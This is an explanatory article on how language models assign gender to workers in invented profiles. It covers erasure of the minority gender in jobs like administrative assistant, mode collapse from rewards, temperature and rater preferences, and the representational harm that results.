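# Gender stereotypes about occupations in language model outputs, and how the minority in a job disappears

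## The administrative assistant example and what it shows

Gender stereotypes about occupations are beliefs that tie a job to one gender, such as the belief that nurses are women and electricians are men. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often write about workers whose gender the user hasn't specified. When someone asks for a story about a nurse, or a sample customer who works as an electrician, the model assigns a gender through a first name, a pronoun or a field in a form. Researchers can count how often each gender appears.

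Suppose that 90 percent of administrative assistants are women, and that someone sends a model 1,000 separate requests for a profile of an administrative assistant without mentioning gender. If the profiles matched the workforce, about 900 would describe women and about 100 would describe men. Suppose instead that all 1,000 profiles describe women. Each profile is believable by itself, but about 100 men are missing from the set. This example is hypothetical and uses round numbers, but real audits have found results close to this.

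Researchers distinguish two kinds of possible harm. Representational harm occurs when a text or picture demeans a group, stereotypes it or leaves it out. Allocative harm occurs when a decision denies people a job, a loan or a service. The missing men are an example of erasure, a representational harm in which a group is absent or nearly absent from portrayals where it belongs. If screening software marked down male applicants for the job, the harm would be allocative.

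In the US workforce, women made up 91.9 percent of the 1,491,000 secretaries and administrative assistants outside legal, medical and executive work in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) table *Employed people by detailed occupation, sex, race, and Hispanic or Latino ethnicity*. That leaves about 121,000 men. The table lists the specialised jobs separately. Women hold 93.5 percent of the executive posts and 98.4 percent of the medical ones, and no share is given for the small legal group. The 2025 figures average eleven months because a government shutdown prevented the October survey, so they are not strictly comparable with other years.

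Other counts are similar. IWPR's *The Numbers Don't Add Up* (2026), a fact sheet from the Institute for Women's Policy Research, gives 91.2 percent for full-time workers in 2025. Data USA's *Secretaries and administrative assistants, except legal, medical, and executive*, a profile built on census survey data, gives 93.2 percent for 2023. An auditor has to choose a reference share, the proportion to compare the model against, and labour statistics are only one option. The example uses 90 percent because it is easy to calculate with.

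### A general rule, an invented person and a real one

Complaints about stereotyping in chatbots often run together three outputs that call for different tests.

A model might write that administrative assistants are women. Linguists call this kind of sentence a generic, meaning a general statement without a number or a word like "all" or "most". The sentence agrees with the official figures if readers take it to mean that most administrative assistants are women, but it is false if they take it to mean that all of them are, because about 121,000 are men.

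A model might instead invent a person with a name, an age, a gender and other details, which designers and researchers call a persona. A profile of Linda, 47, who runs the front office of a school in Ohio, is no more false than a character in a novel, and it would be odd to object that this particular Linda should have been a man.

A model may also guess the gender of a real person, as when a manager asks for a farewell card for "my administrative assistant" and the card uses "she" and "her" throughout. If 90 percent of administrative assistants are women, the guess will be right about nine times in ten, but every wrong card will go to a man. Even one such card is a mistake that its recipient can point out.

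It is sometimes unclear whether a model is guessing a real person's gender or making one up. A piece for UC Davis describes an exchange in which ChatGPT was asked how a mayor's son should address the mayor and answered "Dad" or "Father". ChatGPT was guessing if the question was about a particular mayor, and making up a gender if it wasn't.

It also matters whether the prompt states the worker's gender. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) asked models for short narratives about workers under two conditions. In the "gender-given" condition, the prompt stated the worker's gender, occupation and education. In the "gender-assumed" condition, it left out gender, and the model had to supply one. Only an occupational prompt, which names a job without stating a gender, can reveal which gender a model attaches to the job by itself.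 The 1,000 requests in the administrative assistant example are all occupational prompts, and they produce a set of personas.

### Why "averaging" is a loose word

A model that literally averaged its training data would not produce 1,000 women, though people sometimes explain the result that way. If each woman counts as 1 and each man as 0, a workforce that is 90 percent women has a mean of 0.9. A set of 1,000 profiles with that mean contains 900 women and 100 men.

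Choosing the mode, the most common value, removes the men. The mode of 900 women and 100 men is "woman". It would still be "woman" with 510 women and 490 men, so a rule that always picks the mode can remove a minority of nearly half.

The confusion probably arises because an average is a usable answer for some traits. Data USA gives an average age of 47.3 for people in the job, and a model can easily describe someone who is 47. But when the only options for gender are "male" and "female", as in the labour statistics, each profile must be one or the other, and the 90 percent share of women can show up only across many profiles.

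Always picking the mode, or most common value, makes sense in some settings. In a game where a player scores a point for each correct guess of an administrative assistant's gender, always guessing "woman" is right 90 percent of the time. A player who guesses "woman" at random nine times in ten, to mirror the workforce, is right only 82 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Always guessing "woman" is therefore the best policy for single guesses, even though it never names a man. The same policy works badly for a training manual, a novel or a panel of invented customers, where the answers as a group are supposed to resemble a population. A model has collapsed to the mode when it produces the most common value in nearly every output, so that less common values vanish.

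### One answer and a thousand

A single profile of a woman can't show that a model has collapsed. A model that matched the workforce exactly would return a woman nine times in ten, and it would return ten women in a row about 35 percent of the time. The probability doesn't drop below 1 percent until the run reaches 44. In 1,000 profiles, the model would usually return between about 80 and 120 men, so chance could not plausibly explain a batch with none.

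Erasure, then, is a property of many answers taken together, and Linda's profile alone can't show it. The "Dad" in the mayor anecdote is also weak evidence because it is one sample, and the next might have been "Mom". For this reason, *More of the Same*, by Mickel, De-Arteaga and colleagues, looks for representational bias "at the distribution level", across whole sets of generated personas and biographies.

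In *Generating the Modal Worker*, van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025) ran the nearest real counterpart to the imaginary experiment. They asked four models to generate a profile of a US worker in one of 41 occupations, with no instruction about balance. For each occupation they collected 10,000 profiles from GPT-4, Gemini 2.5 and Mistral-medium, and 1,000 from DeepSeek V3.1. Each request used a fresh session, so a model could not add a man to balance the women it had already described.

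Van der Linden and colleagues then computed the top-1 share for each occupation, which is the proportion of profiles that show whichever gender the model generates most. The median across occupations was 1.00 for DeepSeek and Mistral, so in the typical occupation every profile had the same gender. The median was 0.99 for GPT-4 and 0.89 for Gemini. The researchers call this repetition "modal" generation and contrast it with "distributional" generation, in which a model spreads its answers over the groups. Providers have since retired some of these model versions, so the figures describe recent systems but not the newest ones.

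The older study *LLM Bias Evaluation* (2024) included receptionists, whose job is closer to the administrative assistant's. It had Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B write about people in various jobs, and 0 to 5 percent of the characters were men when the job was receptionist, nurse, interior designer or cashier. By IWPR's figures for 2025, men are about one in ten full-time receptionists and one in three full-time cashiers. The cashier result is more striking because the models nearly left out a much larger minority.

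### How a model picks its words

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary based on the text so far. The software then samples, meaning it draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. A token with a probability of 0.9 is drawn about nine times out of ten, so the same request can produce different answers.

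A setting called temperature adjusts the odds of each token before each draw. Lowering it makes the most likely tokens even more likely, and raising it gives unlikely tokens a better chance. Gadhia and colleagues sampled at four temperatures from 0.2 to 1.0, while van der Linden and colleagues kept each provider's default, reasoning that most users do the same.

A model generates a profile token by token, and some tokens imply a gender, so it needs no separate step to choose one. The form in the van der Linden audit had seven fields, beginning with name, age and gender. If a model fills them in that order, it generates the first name before the gender, and after "Linda" the word "female" is almost certain. Every later "she" follows from the name. The share of men therefore depends on the combined probability of all the men's names relative to all the women's names when the model generates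 the first name. If the women's names add up to 0.9, about 100 men will appear in 1,000 profiles. If no men appear at all, the combined probability of the women's names must be very close to 1, whether training produced that probability or the sampling settings raised it.

### Where the probabilities come from

Training sets a model's probabilities in stages. Gadhia and colleagues chose OLMo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, because the institute releases the training data and a copy of the model after each stage.

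In the first stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of raw text. After each prediction, the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that came next more probable. The result is a base model, which continues text but has not learned to follow instructions. To get a narrative from the OLMo 3 base model, the researchers had to write the opening lines and let the model continue.

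The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on requests paired with suitable replies, about 2.1 million of them for OLMo 3, and learns to answer a request instead of just continuing the text. Preference training then uses pairs of replies to the same request, one marked as better, and makes the better kind more probable. Finally, in reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and the training strengthens whatever earned a reward. For OLMo 3, these are tasks that a program can check, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer. The stages after training on raw text are together called post-training.

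None of these stages is designed to make the model's output match the labour force. Training on raw text rewards a model for predicting how people write about administrative assistants, which may not match who holds the job. Post-training can then shift the odds in either direction, even if nobody involved was thinking about gender.

### A second explanation for the 1,000 women

Two explanations fit the result equally well. The model may be dropping the 10 percent minority in favor of the 90 percent majority, or it may write about women most of the time, whatever the job.

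There is good evidence for such a habit. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025) collected 7,950 stories from each of ten models, covering 106 occupations. The share of female characters typically ranged from 65 to more than 80 percent. Women were the main characters in at least 80 percent of the stories for 35 occupations, while men reached that share in only five. Mickel and colleagues also found more women than men across occupations in generated personas and biographies.

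A model can even collapse to the gender that is rarer in the real job. Women are 23 percent of chefs in the labour statistics that van der Linden and colleagues used, yet the chefs their four models generated were 59 to 100 percent women, depending on the model. "The mode" here means the most common gender in the model's output, which need not be the most common gender in the workforce.

Auditors call it a shift when one gender is over-represented by a similar amount across jobs, and exaggeration when jobs that lean towards one gender lean further the same way in the model's output. A shift towards women and exaggeration would both raise the share of women among administrative assistants, so this job alone cannot tell them apart, but jobs held mostly by men can. *LLM Bias Evaluation* found that 95 to 100 percent of butchers, firefighters and construction workers were men in most sets of stories,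 which a general preference for women cannot explain. But only 1 percent of Gemini 1.5 Pro's software engineers were men, in an occupation that is about 80 percent male, which exaggeration of the real majority cannot explain.

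## How a 90 percent share becomes every answer

If women make up 90 percent of the workers in a job, a model asked 1,000 times to describe one of those workers can describe a woman every time. This can result from a reward for correct answers, a sampling setting, or the preferences of the people who rate the model's replies. Researchers have mostly studied these effects with coin flips, survey questions and image labels, so the link to gender and jobs is often an inference.

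### Rewards for correct answers

Someone who always guesses that an administrative assistant is a woman is right 90 percent of the time, while someone who mirrors the workforce, guessing "woman" 90 percent of the time and "man" 10 percent, is right 82 percent of the time. Always naming the majority is also more accurate for any other majority. If the majority has a share p, always naming it is right p of the time, while mirroring is right p² + (1 − p)² of the time, which is lower by (1 − p)(2p − 1). The difference peaks at 12.5 points when the share is 75 percent, and is still about 1 point at 51 percent.

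Mixing the two answers also scores lower than always saying "woman". A player who says "woman" with probability q is right 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) of the time, which simplifies to 0.1 + 0.8q. This score rises in a straight line with q, so a system that learns from it gains by raising q all the way to 1, even after q passes 0.9.

In *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (2018), Leino, Black and colleagues worked out the same logic for classifiers, which are programs that sort cases into categories by their features. When the features barely separate two categories, the most accurate classifier relies on how common each category is, and it can assign nearly every case to the more common one. They derived a formula for how much the classifier overpredicts the majority when the features follow bell curves. With a majority of 75 percent and category averages half a standard deviation apart, the classifier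 picks the majority almost every time. If women are 90 percent of the cases and the averages are a full standard deviation apart, the same formula gives "woman" for about 99 percent of the predictions.

The effect also appeared in the four real data sets that Leino and colleagues tested, where the excess ran from 2 to 12 points. In the most skewed set, a category with 78 percent of the cases got about 90 percent of the predictions. The researchers showed that correcting this kind of excess makes the classifier less accurate, but they also found an avoidable kind. With too little training data, a common training method gives too much weight to weak clues, and if most of these point to one category, the classifier over-predicts it. Removing those clues reduced the skew without hurting accuracy, so a developer can't assume that a model needs its skew to be accurate.

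One example they cite does involve gender. In the data for a system that labelled activities in photographs, women were twice as likely as men to be the person cooking, making up about 67 percent of the cooks. In the system's predictions, they were five times as likely, making up about 83 percent.

Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, tested image classifiers under tighter control. They inverted some of the images to create two artificial groups, and varied how strongly group and category went together. The classifiers consistently exaggerated the link, except at the two extremes. They added no skew when group and category were unrelated, and could not add any when group fully determined category. The size of the effect depended on the model's capacity, the amount of training data and the point in training. For one training setting, the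 value that gave the best accuracy did not give the least exaggeration.

A language model's first stage of training, on raw text, should preserve the men among administrative assistants in whatever proportion the text contains them. It should do so even though a request for an assistant's profile looks like an extreme case of weak features, with no clue to gender beyond the job title. The training penalizes the model by minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, rather than scoring it on correct guesses. Suppose that 90 percent of the assistants in the text are women and that a single word reveals the gender. A model that gives "woman" a probability of 0.9 has an average penalty of 0.325. At 0.99 the average is 0.470, because the penalty for each man is much larger, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches 1. The average penalty is lowest at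 exactly 0.9, the share of women in the text.

The accuracy argument applies to the later training, where a model produces whole answers and earns a reward for each. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising the average reward is enough to concentrate a model on a few outcomes, which would explain why collapse persists even after careful tuning. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) point out in *Sample What You Say* that standard rewards score one response at a time. No single score can therefore show that the men are missing.

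The idea that this produced the all-female sets in audits is still an inference. The experiments by Leino and Hall did not involve job titles, and a developer has little reason to reward a model for guessing an invented person's gender, since there is no right answer. The argument fits better for tasks that have one, such as working out whom a pronoun refers to. A model could carry a habit learned on those tasks over to invented people, but that is a further assumption.

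### What temperature does to 90 percent

Even if a model's probabilities match the workforce, the sampling software can make the minority appear less often. The temperature setting, T, raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If "woman" has a probability of 0.9 and "man" has 0.1, the odds are 9 to 1, and temperature changes them to 9^(1/T) to 1. At T = 0.5, the odds become 9² to 1, or 81 to 1.

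| Temperature | Odds of "woman" | Share of women | Men expected in 1,000 profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 3 to 1 | 75.0% | 250 |
| 1.0 | 9 to 1 | 90.0% | 100 |
| 0.7 | 23 to 1 | 95.8% | 42 |
| 0.5 | 81 to 1 | 98.8% | 12 |
| 0.2 | 59,049 to 1 | 99.998% | 0.02 |

As T approaches 0, the share of women approaches 100 percent.

A low temperature shrinks a large minority less than always picking the most likely answer does. A majority of 51 percent becomes 52 percent at T = 0.5 and only 55 percent at T = 0.2. This limits how much temperature can explain. Men are about one in three full-time cashiers, yet they were at most 5 percent of the cashiers in the stories that *LLM Bias Evaluation* collected. If the models' own probabilities had matched the workforce, it would have taken a temperature of about 0.24 to shrink the men's share that far. At T = 1, temperature leaves the model's probabilities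 unchanged, so any collapse comes from the probabilities themselves.

The table also assumes that a single choice between two words determines the gender. That is true of a form whose first field is "gender", or a story whose first clue to the gender is "she" or "he". It isn't true of the profiles in the audit by van der Linden and colleagues if the model filled in the name first, because temperature then acts on the probabilities of individual names rather than of two gender words.

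Lowering the temperature T favours the most probable name, which may not belong to the most probable gender, so it can reverse the majority. Suppose that 30 women's names have a probability of 3 percent each, for a total of 90 percent, and one man's name, James, has the other 10 percent. At T = 0.5, the share of men rises from 10 to 27 percent, because James is more probable than any one of the women's names. As T approaches 0, every assistant is called James.

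Real models do concentrate on a few names. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, generated 44,782 stories with 20 models in four languages and found that names such as Elara and Elias kept recurring. Under ordinary prompting, two characters drawn at random from a model's stories had the same name 7.3 percent of the time on average. The researchers also note that a name is chosen once and then used throughout a story, which supports the idea that one early word can determine everything after it. They didn't measure gender, so their figures can't show whether the recurring names make women or men more common in a particular job.

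### What raters prefer

Post-training can have the same effect as a low temperature, and users cannot turn it off. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) trace this to what they call typicality bias, the tendency of people who compare a model's replies to favour familiar text. They base the idea on psychological findings that people like what they have met before and judge text that is easy to process as truer and better.

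To test for the bias, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of replies from HelpSteer, a public set of human ratings. Both replies in a pair answered the same request, and raters had marked them as equally correct. The researchers measured how probable each reply was under a base model, as a proxy for how typical it was. Raters gave higher helpfulness scores to the more typical reply. The weight of typicality in the scores, written α, was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with a margin of 0.07.

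A short derivation turns this preference into collapse. Let p be the base model's probability of a particular reply. Leaving out random noise, the score that raters give the reply is

score = quality + α × log p

where α is greater than 0 if raters favour typical text. Preference training raises the average score but also charges the model for moving away from the base model. The size of that charge depends on a number β, which the developer sets. Mathematicians have already solved this kind of problem. The best new probability for each reply is proportional to

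p × exp(score / β)

Substituting the score, the part with α becomes exp(α × log p / β), which is the same as p raised to the power α/β. The new probability is therefore proportional to

p^(1 + α/β) × exp(quality / β)

If several replies are equally good, the quality factor is the same for all of them and cancels out. Each reply's probability is then its probability under the base model, raised to a power greater than 1 and rescaled.

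Temperature has the same effect, with 1/T as the power. If α and β are equal, training applies a power of 2, equivalent to T = 0.5, and raises women's share from 90 percent in the base model to 98.8 percent. The powers multiply, so running the trained model at T = 0.7 gives a total power of about 2.9, and 1,000 profiles would contain about two men. This again assumes that a single choice between two options determines the gender.

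Profiles of invented assistants fit the condition of equal quality well, since a profile of a man is no worse than one of a woman. A rater might still find the woman's profile slightly more natural. This preference could be too faint to notice in any one case, but training adds it up over many comparisons.

The measured values of α show the direction of the effect better than its size. Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole reply. Developers also use different values of β. Putting 0.57 into the formula therefore can't predict how far the share of men will fall in a particular model's answers.

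The same formula also distinguishes exaggeration from a shift. Suppose the base model reproduces the share of women in two jobs, 90 percent in one and 20 percent in the other. A power of 2 exaggerates both imbalances. It turns odds of 9 to 1 into 81 to 1 in the first job, raising women's share to about 99 percent, and odds of 1 to 4 into 1 to 16 in the second, lowering their share to about 6 percent.

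Suppose instead that raters score profiles of women a little higher, whatever the job, enough to multiply the odds of a woman by 4. The odds rise to 36 to 1 in the first job, or 97 percent women, and become even in the second. This is a shift towards women in both jobs. Women made up 99 percent of Gemini 1.5 Pro's software engineers. Typicality bias alone can't produce that result if the base model reflected the occupation, which is mostly men. Either the base model already leaned towards women for that job, or something in post-training pushed it that way.

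Story-writing experiments support the general claim that post-training narrows what models produce. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) compared stories opening with "Once upon a time" from base models and from their instruction-tuned versions, which have learned to follow requests. The tuned versions' stories were much less varied. Asking for a brainstorm first, or for several different stories in one reply, did not remove the drop in variety. Larger tuned models mostly wrote less varied stories than smaller ones.

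Besides human ratings, repetition in the training data could also narrow a model's output. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite a study by Hamilton and Mimno that traced one repeated pattern, a character named Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in the post-training data of an open model, so the model could have learned the pattern by imitation. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning does not inherently narrow a model's output. Depending on the model and the data, the output could be less or more varied than the target, and fine-tuning could bring it closer in either case.

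Zhang and colleagues tested their explanation on tasks such as jokes, poems and lists of US states, but not on the gender of workers. Gadhia and colleagues came closer to a direct test by comparing workers' gender in outputs from different training stages of OLMo 3. However, a change between stages isn't enough to show that raters' preference for familiar text caused it.

### Describing a distribution and drawing from it

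A model that never produces a male administrative assistant may still be able to state that about 10 percent of people in that job are men. Experiments with simpler choices suggest that telling the model the right share would not fix the output.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, gave GPT-4o a target distribution in the prompt, such as 70 percent A and 30 percent B, and asked it to draw one answer. They repeated the request 200 times at a temperature of 1, and the model answered A every time. When they instead asked it to describe the distribution in a single request, it correctly gave 70 and 30 percent.

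The model used the instruction to find an allowed answer and then gave that answer every time. When the researchers swapped the target to 30 percent A and 70 percent B, the repeated answer changed from A to B. When the target put half the probability on the first of five options and half on the last, the model never chose the three middle options, which the target ruled out, but it never chose the last one either.

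Raising the temperature doesn't correct such a model. On some targets, the two leading options were 14 units apart on the logarithmic scale that models use internally, which means odds of more than a million to one. Restoring a 70/30 split would take a temperature of about 17, but the service allowed at most 2.

Part of the problem is that the model has no good source of randomness. Asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it answered 42 in 78 percent of calls. For 1 to 10, it answered 7 in 97 percent. When Jang and colleagues told it not to pick 42, it answered 37 in 52 percent of calls. Mozo Quesada and colleagues found a similar effect with character names, where banning the most frequent names led to overuse of others. By analogy, forbidding "Linda" might just lead the model to name most assistants "Susan".

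Jang and colleagues also measured how the error grows across training stages. They used total variation distance, which for two options is the difference between the model's share and the target share. A perfect match scores 0, and a model that returns only women when the target is 90 percent women scores 0.1. The average error over five targets, including coins and five-way choices, was 0.236 for the base model in the OLMo 2 family. It rose to 0.321 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.411 after preference training and 0.442 after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks.

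Not all further training causes this. A version of the Qwen2.5 base model trained further on text and code, without instructions, had an error of 0.168, slightly lower than the original's 0.203. The instruction-tuned version had an error of 0.540. In another test, the researchers added part of the weight changes from instruction tuning to a base model, and the error rose as they added more.

Raters' typicality bias may add to the collapse, but it can't be the only cause. The error in OLMo 2 rose during supervised fine-tuning, before preference training began. It also more than doubled in a Mistral model whose public description mentions supervised fine-tuning but no training on human preferences. Post-training made sampling worse on average, but not in every case. On the target of 70 and 30 percent, the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B missed by only 0.02, while its base model missed by 0.15.

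Arabi and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on six common families of distributions. For five of them, it correctly identified the family and its parameters for at least 90 percent of the targets, but its draws were far from the target distributions. When the prompt described a coin with a 0.005 chance of heads, the model gave heads a probability of 0.678.

The model's probabilities for that coin were wrong before any sampling took place. Collapse to the mode would have produced almost no heads, because tails is favored by 199 to 1. Temperature can't explain the result either. Starting from the correct probabilities, lowering the temperature pushes heads towards 0, and raising it pushes heads towards 0.5 but never past it. The model may simply be biased towards the word "heads", which GPT-4o also gave in 85 percent of supposedly fair flips in the tests by Jang and colleagues,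 but that is a guess.

The coin example shows auditors that a model can err in either direction. A model could state that 90 percent of administrative assistants are women and still return mostly men, just as the four models that van der Linden and colleagues tested returned mostly women for chefs, a job held mostly by men. Collapse to the mode is one form of a broader mismatch between the shares a model can state and the shares it produces.

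Arabi and colleagues then searched for the best temperature for each of 100 new targets, using the right answer to choose it. Even with that advantage, temperature removed only 19 percent of the error. They also report that *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026), by Gu and colleagues, found evidence that post-training moves a model's samples further from the stated distribution, in agreement with Jang and colleagues. Gu and colleagues print one response in which a long string of digits settles into a repeating cycle of all ten. Each digit appears equally often in the cycle, so the shares are right, but the draws aren't random, because anyone who has seen one cycle can predict the rest.

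The studies disagree about how reliable the stated probabilities are. In tests by Jang and colleagues, GPT-4o's descriptions missed the target by only 0.03 on average. When Arabi and colleagues had the small Qwen model list answers with probabilities, the list was as wrong as the model's draws. Zhang and colleagues had better results with larger models. When they repeatedly asked a model for a US state, it kept returning a few, such as California and Texas. When they asked for the states with their probabilities, Claude 4 Sonnet came close to how often each state's name appears in a large collection of training text. Asking for several answers with their probabilities is a remedy called verbalized sampling. Arabi and colleagues instead train the model to match a stated distribution.

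The problem also affects invented survey respondents, which are similar to personas. Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o descriptions of people that included their sex, age, education and income, and put the same survey question to the same person 50 times. For 57 percent of the combinations of person and question, all 50 answers were identical. Pooling the answers of 100 such respondents gave an error of 0.46 against the real survey results, while asking once for the overall distribution gave an error of 0.22.

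None of these tests asked a model to sample a worker's gender. The tests with coins and lettered options also stated the target in the prompt, whereas a prompt about an occupation doesn't state the share. If a model can't reproduce a share it is given, there is little reason to expect it to reproduce one it must supply itself, but this is again an inference.

### From "most" to a general rule

A model can also leave out the men in a single sentence, by writing that administrative assistants are women. This omission depends on how people and models understand generics, which are statements about a group without a word like "most" or "all", and not on sampling.

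Generic statements can be true despite exceptions. "Birds fly" is true even though penguins don't, and "ducks lay eggs" is true even though male ducks don't. Cilleruelo Calderón, Allaway and colleagues (2024) point out in *Generics are puzzling. Can language models find the missing piece?* that people accept "mosquitoes carry malaria" although fewer than 1 percent of mosquitoes do.

A large majority doesn't make a generic true, either. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Kirkpatrick and Sterken, 2025) gives the example "Canadians are right-handed", which is false as a generic although most Canadians are right-handed. The sentence suggests that right-handedness has something to do with being Canadian.

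Abassy, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?*, describe an attempt by Ryu and colleagues to predict people's judgements from two ratings. Prevalence, P, runs from 0 to 100 and measures how likely a member of the group is to have the property. Cue validity, C, runs from −3 to 3 and measures how strongly the property points to the group. For sentences that describe a feature, the predicted acceptability, also on a scale from −3 to 3, is

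A = −1.81 + 0.04P + 1.16C − 0.01PC

When P is 90, as for women among administrative assistants, the formula becomes about 1.8 + 0.26C. The prediction then lies between about 1 and 2.6 whatever the cue validity, so people should accept the sentence. But the formula gives the same range for "Canadians are right-handed", if nine in ten of them are, and people reject that sentence.

Researchers explain the difference by distinguishing properties that are characteristic of a group from those that are merely common in it. Stereotypes about jobs enter here, because someone who accepts "administrative assistants are women" may be treating being a woman as part of the job rather than a fact about who currently holds it. We can't tell from the official 90 percent share whether they are right to do so.

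People also infer a lot from a generic once they have accepted it. Cimpian, Brandone and Gelman (2010) summed up their findings in the title *Generic statements require little evidence for acceptance but have powerful implications*. A writer may use a generic when only a modest share of a group fits it, and a reader may then take it to cover nearly everyone. Abassy and colleagues note that people often even agree that "all ducks lay eggs", an error that psychologists call generic overgeneralisation. A writer who has seen a figure of 90 percent can therefore leave a reader believing it is close to 100, without either of them stating a number. Cimpian, Brandone and Gelman also found that people accept generics about dangerous properties on especially thin evidence, but that finding has little bearing on the gender of office staff.

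Language models make similar errors. Abassy and colleagues report that Allaway and colleagues (2024) found that models treat generics as universal claims and struggle with exceptions. Kirkpatrick and Sterken saw signs of the same problem in 28 models, most of them released in 2023 and 2024. They gave the models premises such as "Cats are cute" and "Chuck is a cat". It is reasonable to infer by default that Chuck is cute, but the conclusion isn't certain, because Chuck might be an exception. On average, the models answered correctly 80 percent of the time when asked about a default inference, but only 25 percent of the time when asked whether the conclusion followed deductively.

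Kirkpatrick and Sterken acknowledge that some of those models may simply have tended to answer "yes". The models did much better when the prompt included the exception, answering 87 percent of the questions correctly. For occupations, this suggests that a model would usually stop inferring that Sam is a woman once it is told he is a man, but an occupational prompt never gives it that information.

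Cilleruelo Calderón and colleagues tested a Mistral model without asking it direct questions. They placed "all", "most" or "some" in front of a generic and recorded which word led the model to give the rest of the sentence the highest probability. "All" and "most" were each the best fit for about 40 percent of naturally occurring generics, and "some" was the best fit for about 18 percent. The 40 percent for "all" is not an error rate, because some generics, such as "beetles are insects", are true without exception.

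Their test on stereotypes gave more troubling results. "All" fitted best for negative stereotypes about social groups, and "most" fitted best for positive ones. For real negative stereotypes, changing the subject from a plural noun to "people who are" plus an adjective made "some" the best fit. The instruction-tuned model chose "all" less often than its base model for real groups, but still chose it often for invented groups with negative traits.

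The twelve models that Abassy and colleagues tested did better on the central example. Most of the larger ones rejected "Canadians are right-handed", as people do, and nearly all rated right-handedness as not characteristic of Canadians. The models' answers depended most on whether they rated a statement as factually accurate, but they still rejected up to a quarter of the statements they rated accurate. Newer and larger models may therefore be less likely to accept a rule based on a 90 percent share when someone asks them to judge it.

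Abassy and colleagues did not test generics about social groups separately. They leave that to future work, and note that overgeneralising may do the most harm when it is about social groups. The stereotype test by Cilleruelo Calderón and colleagues covered social groups but not the gender make-up of jobs. Judging a sentence is also a different task from inventing a person. A model might reject the sentence "administrative assistants are women" and still invent 1,000 administrative assistants who are all women.

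## Who is harmed when the minority disappears

When a model portrays all 1,000 administrative assistants as women, any harm must come from the portrayal itself, because no man has been denied a job. Researchers disagree about what that harm is. They also know far more about what models write than about how readers react to it, and many of the experiments on people's beliefs used pictures.

### What makes a portrayal harmful

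Barocas, Crawford, Shapiro and Wallach drew the distinction between allocative and representational harm in 2017, when research on fair algorithms dealt mostly with decisions such as hiring and lending. Chien and Danks (2024), in *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms*, illustrate the difference with an algorithm that labels someone a credit risk, though the bank approves the loan anyway. The applicant has lost nothing material, but if the label is wrong and leads them to think badly of themselves, the harm is representational.

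Chien and Danks also surveyed how other researchers classify representational harms, and found nine recurring types. Stereotyping and erasure both apply to the 1,000 profiles, because the set ties the job to women and leaves out the men. Demeaning language, another common type, doesn't apply, because a profile like Linda's can be warm and respectful even when the set has no men. The survey also lists the denial of self-identification, which includes misgendering, as when the farewell card refers to a male assistant as "she".

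A list of types doesn't explain why leaving people out harms them. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (2025) argues that vague definitions of representational harm have led to invalid measurements and ineffective fixes, and it proposes a stricter definition. Speech act theory, which goes back to the philosopher J. L. Austin, separates what a speaker does in saying something, such as warning someone, from the effect on the listener, such as alarm. For a language model, the output is the act and the harm is its real-world effect.

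Chien and Danks want to count mental effects as well as behaviour. Nearly every definition in their survey covers only behaviour, meaning how people visibly treat a group. They object that this approach assumes people will believe a biased output when they see it, although readers have their own experience and judgement. It also leaves open whether skewed portrayals cause inequality or only reflect it. Finally, they argue that an unflattering association isn't always wrong. Showing less-educated people as worse credit risks, for example, may describe the economy accurately and help officials design better policy.

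Their own definition covers changes in what people believe, feel or consider possible, if those changes could lead to harm. Behaviour is then evidence of the harm rather than the harm itself. By this definition, a portrayal harms a boy who stops thinking he could do office work, even if everyone treats him as before.

Such changes are hard to measure, however. Psychologists have questionnaires for regret, stress and self-esteem, but Chien and Danks accept that a chatbot can't survey its users before and after every conversation. Tracing a change in someone's ambitions to a particular conversation might take years of follow-up.

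One could also argue that erasure wrongs the missing men even if it affects no reader. A company history that left out every man who had worked in its offices would be unfair to them even if it changed nobody's view of office work. On this view, an audit that finds no men in a model's outputs is enough to establish harm. If the harm depends on the effects on readers, the audit establishes only a risk, and researchers would have to study readers to find out whether the harm occurs.

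Effects on readers' beliefs are hard to study because nobody reads all 1,000 profiles. If 1,000 people each ask for one, each of them sees one plausible woman and has nothing to compare her with. Any effect would have to build up through repeated exposure to this model, other models and everything else people read and watch.

### Who is affected

Men who work as administrative assistants are the most obvious case, since they are the ones missing from the outputs. Chien and Danks list "reduction in options considered" as an example of harm and illustrate it with nursing, where men face questions about their competence and masculinity. A man may rule out office work for the same reason, and stories and training manuals that keep showing female assistants would do nothing to change his mind. The effect on any one man is probably tiny, but Chien and Danks point out that a minute change in one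 person's likelihood of applying for a job can matter when added up across a whole group.

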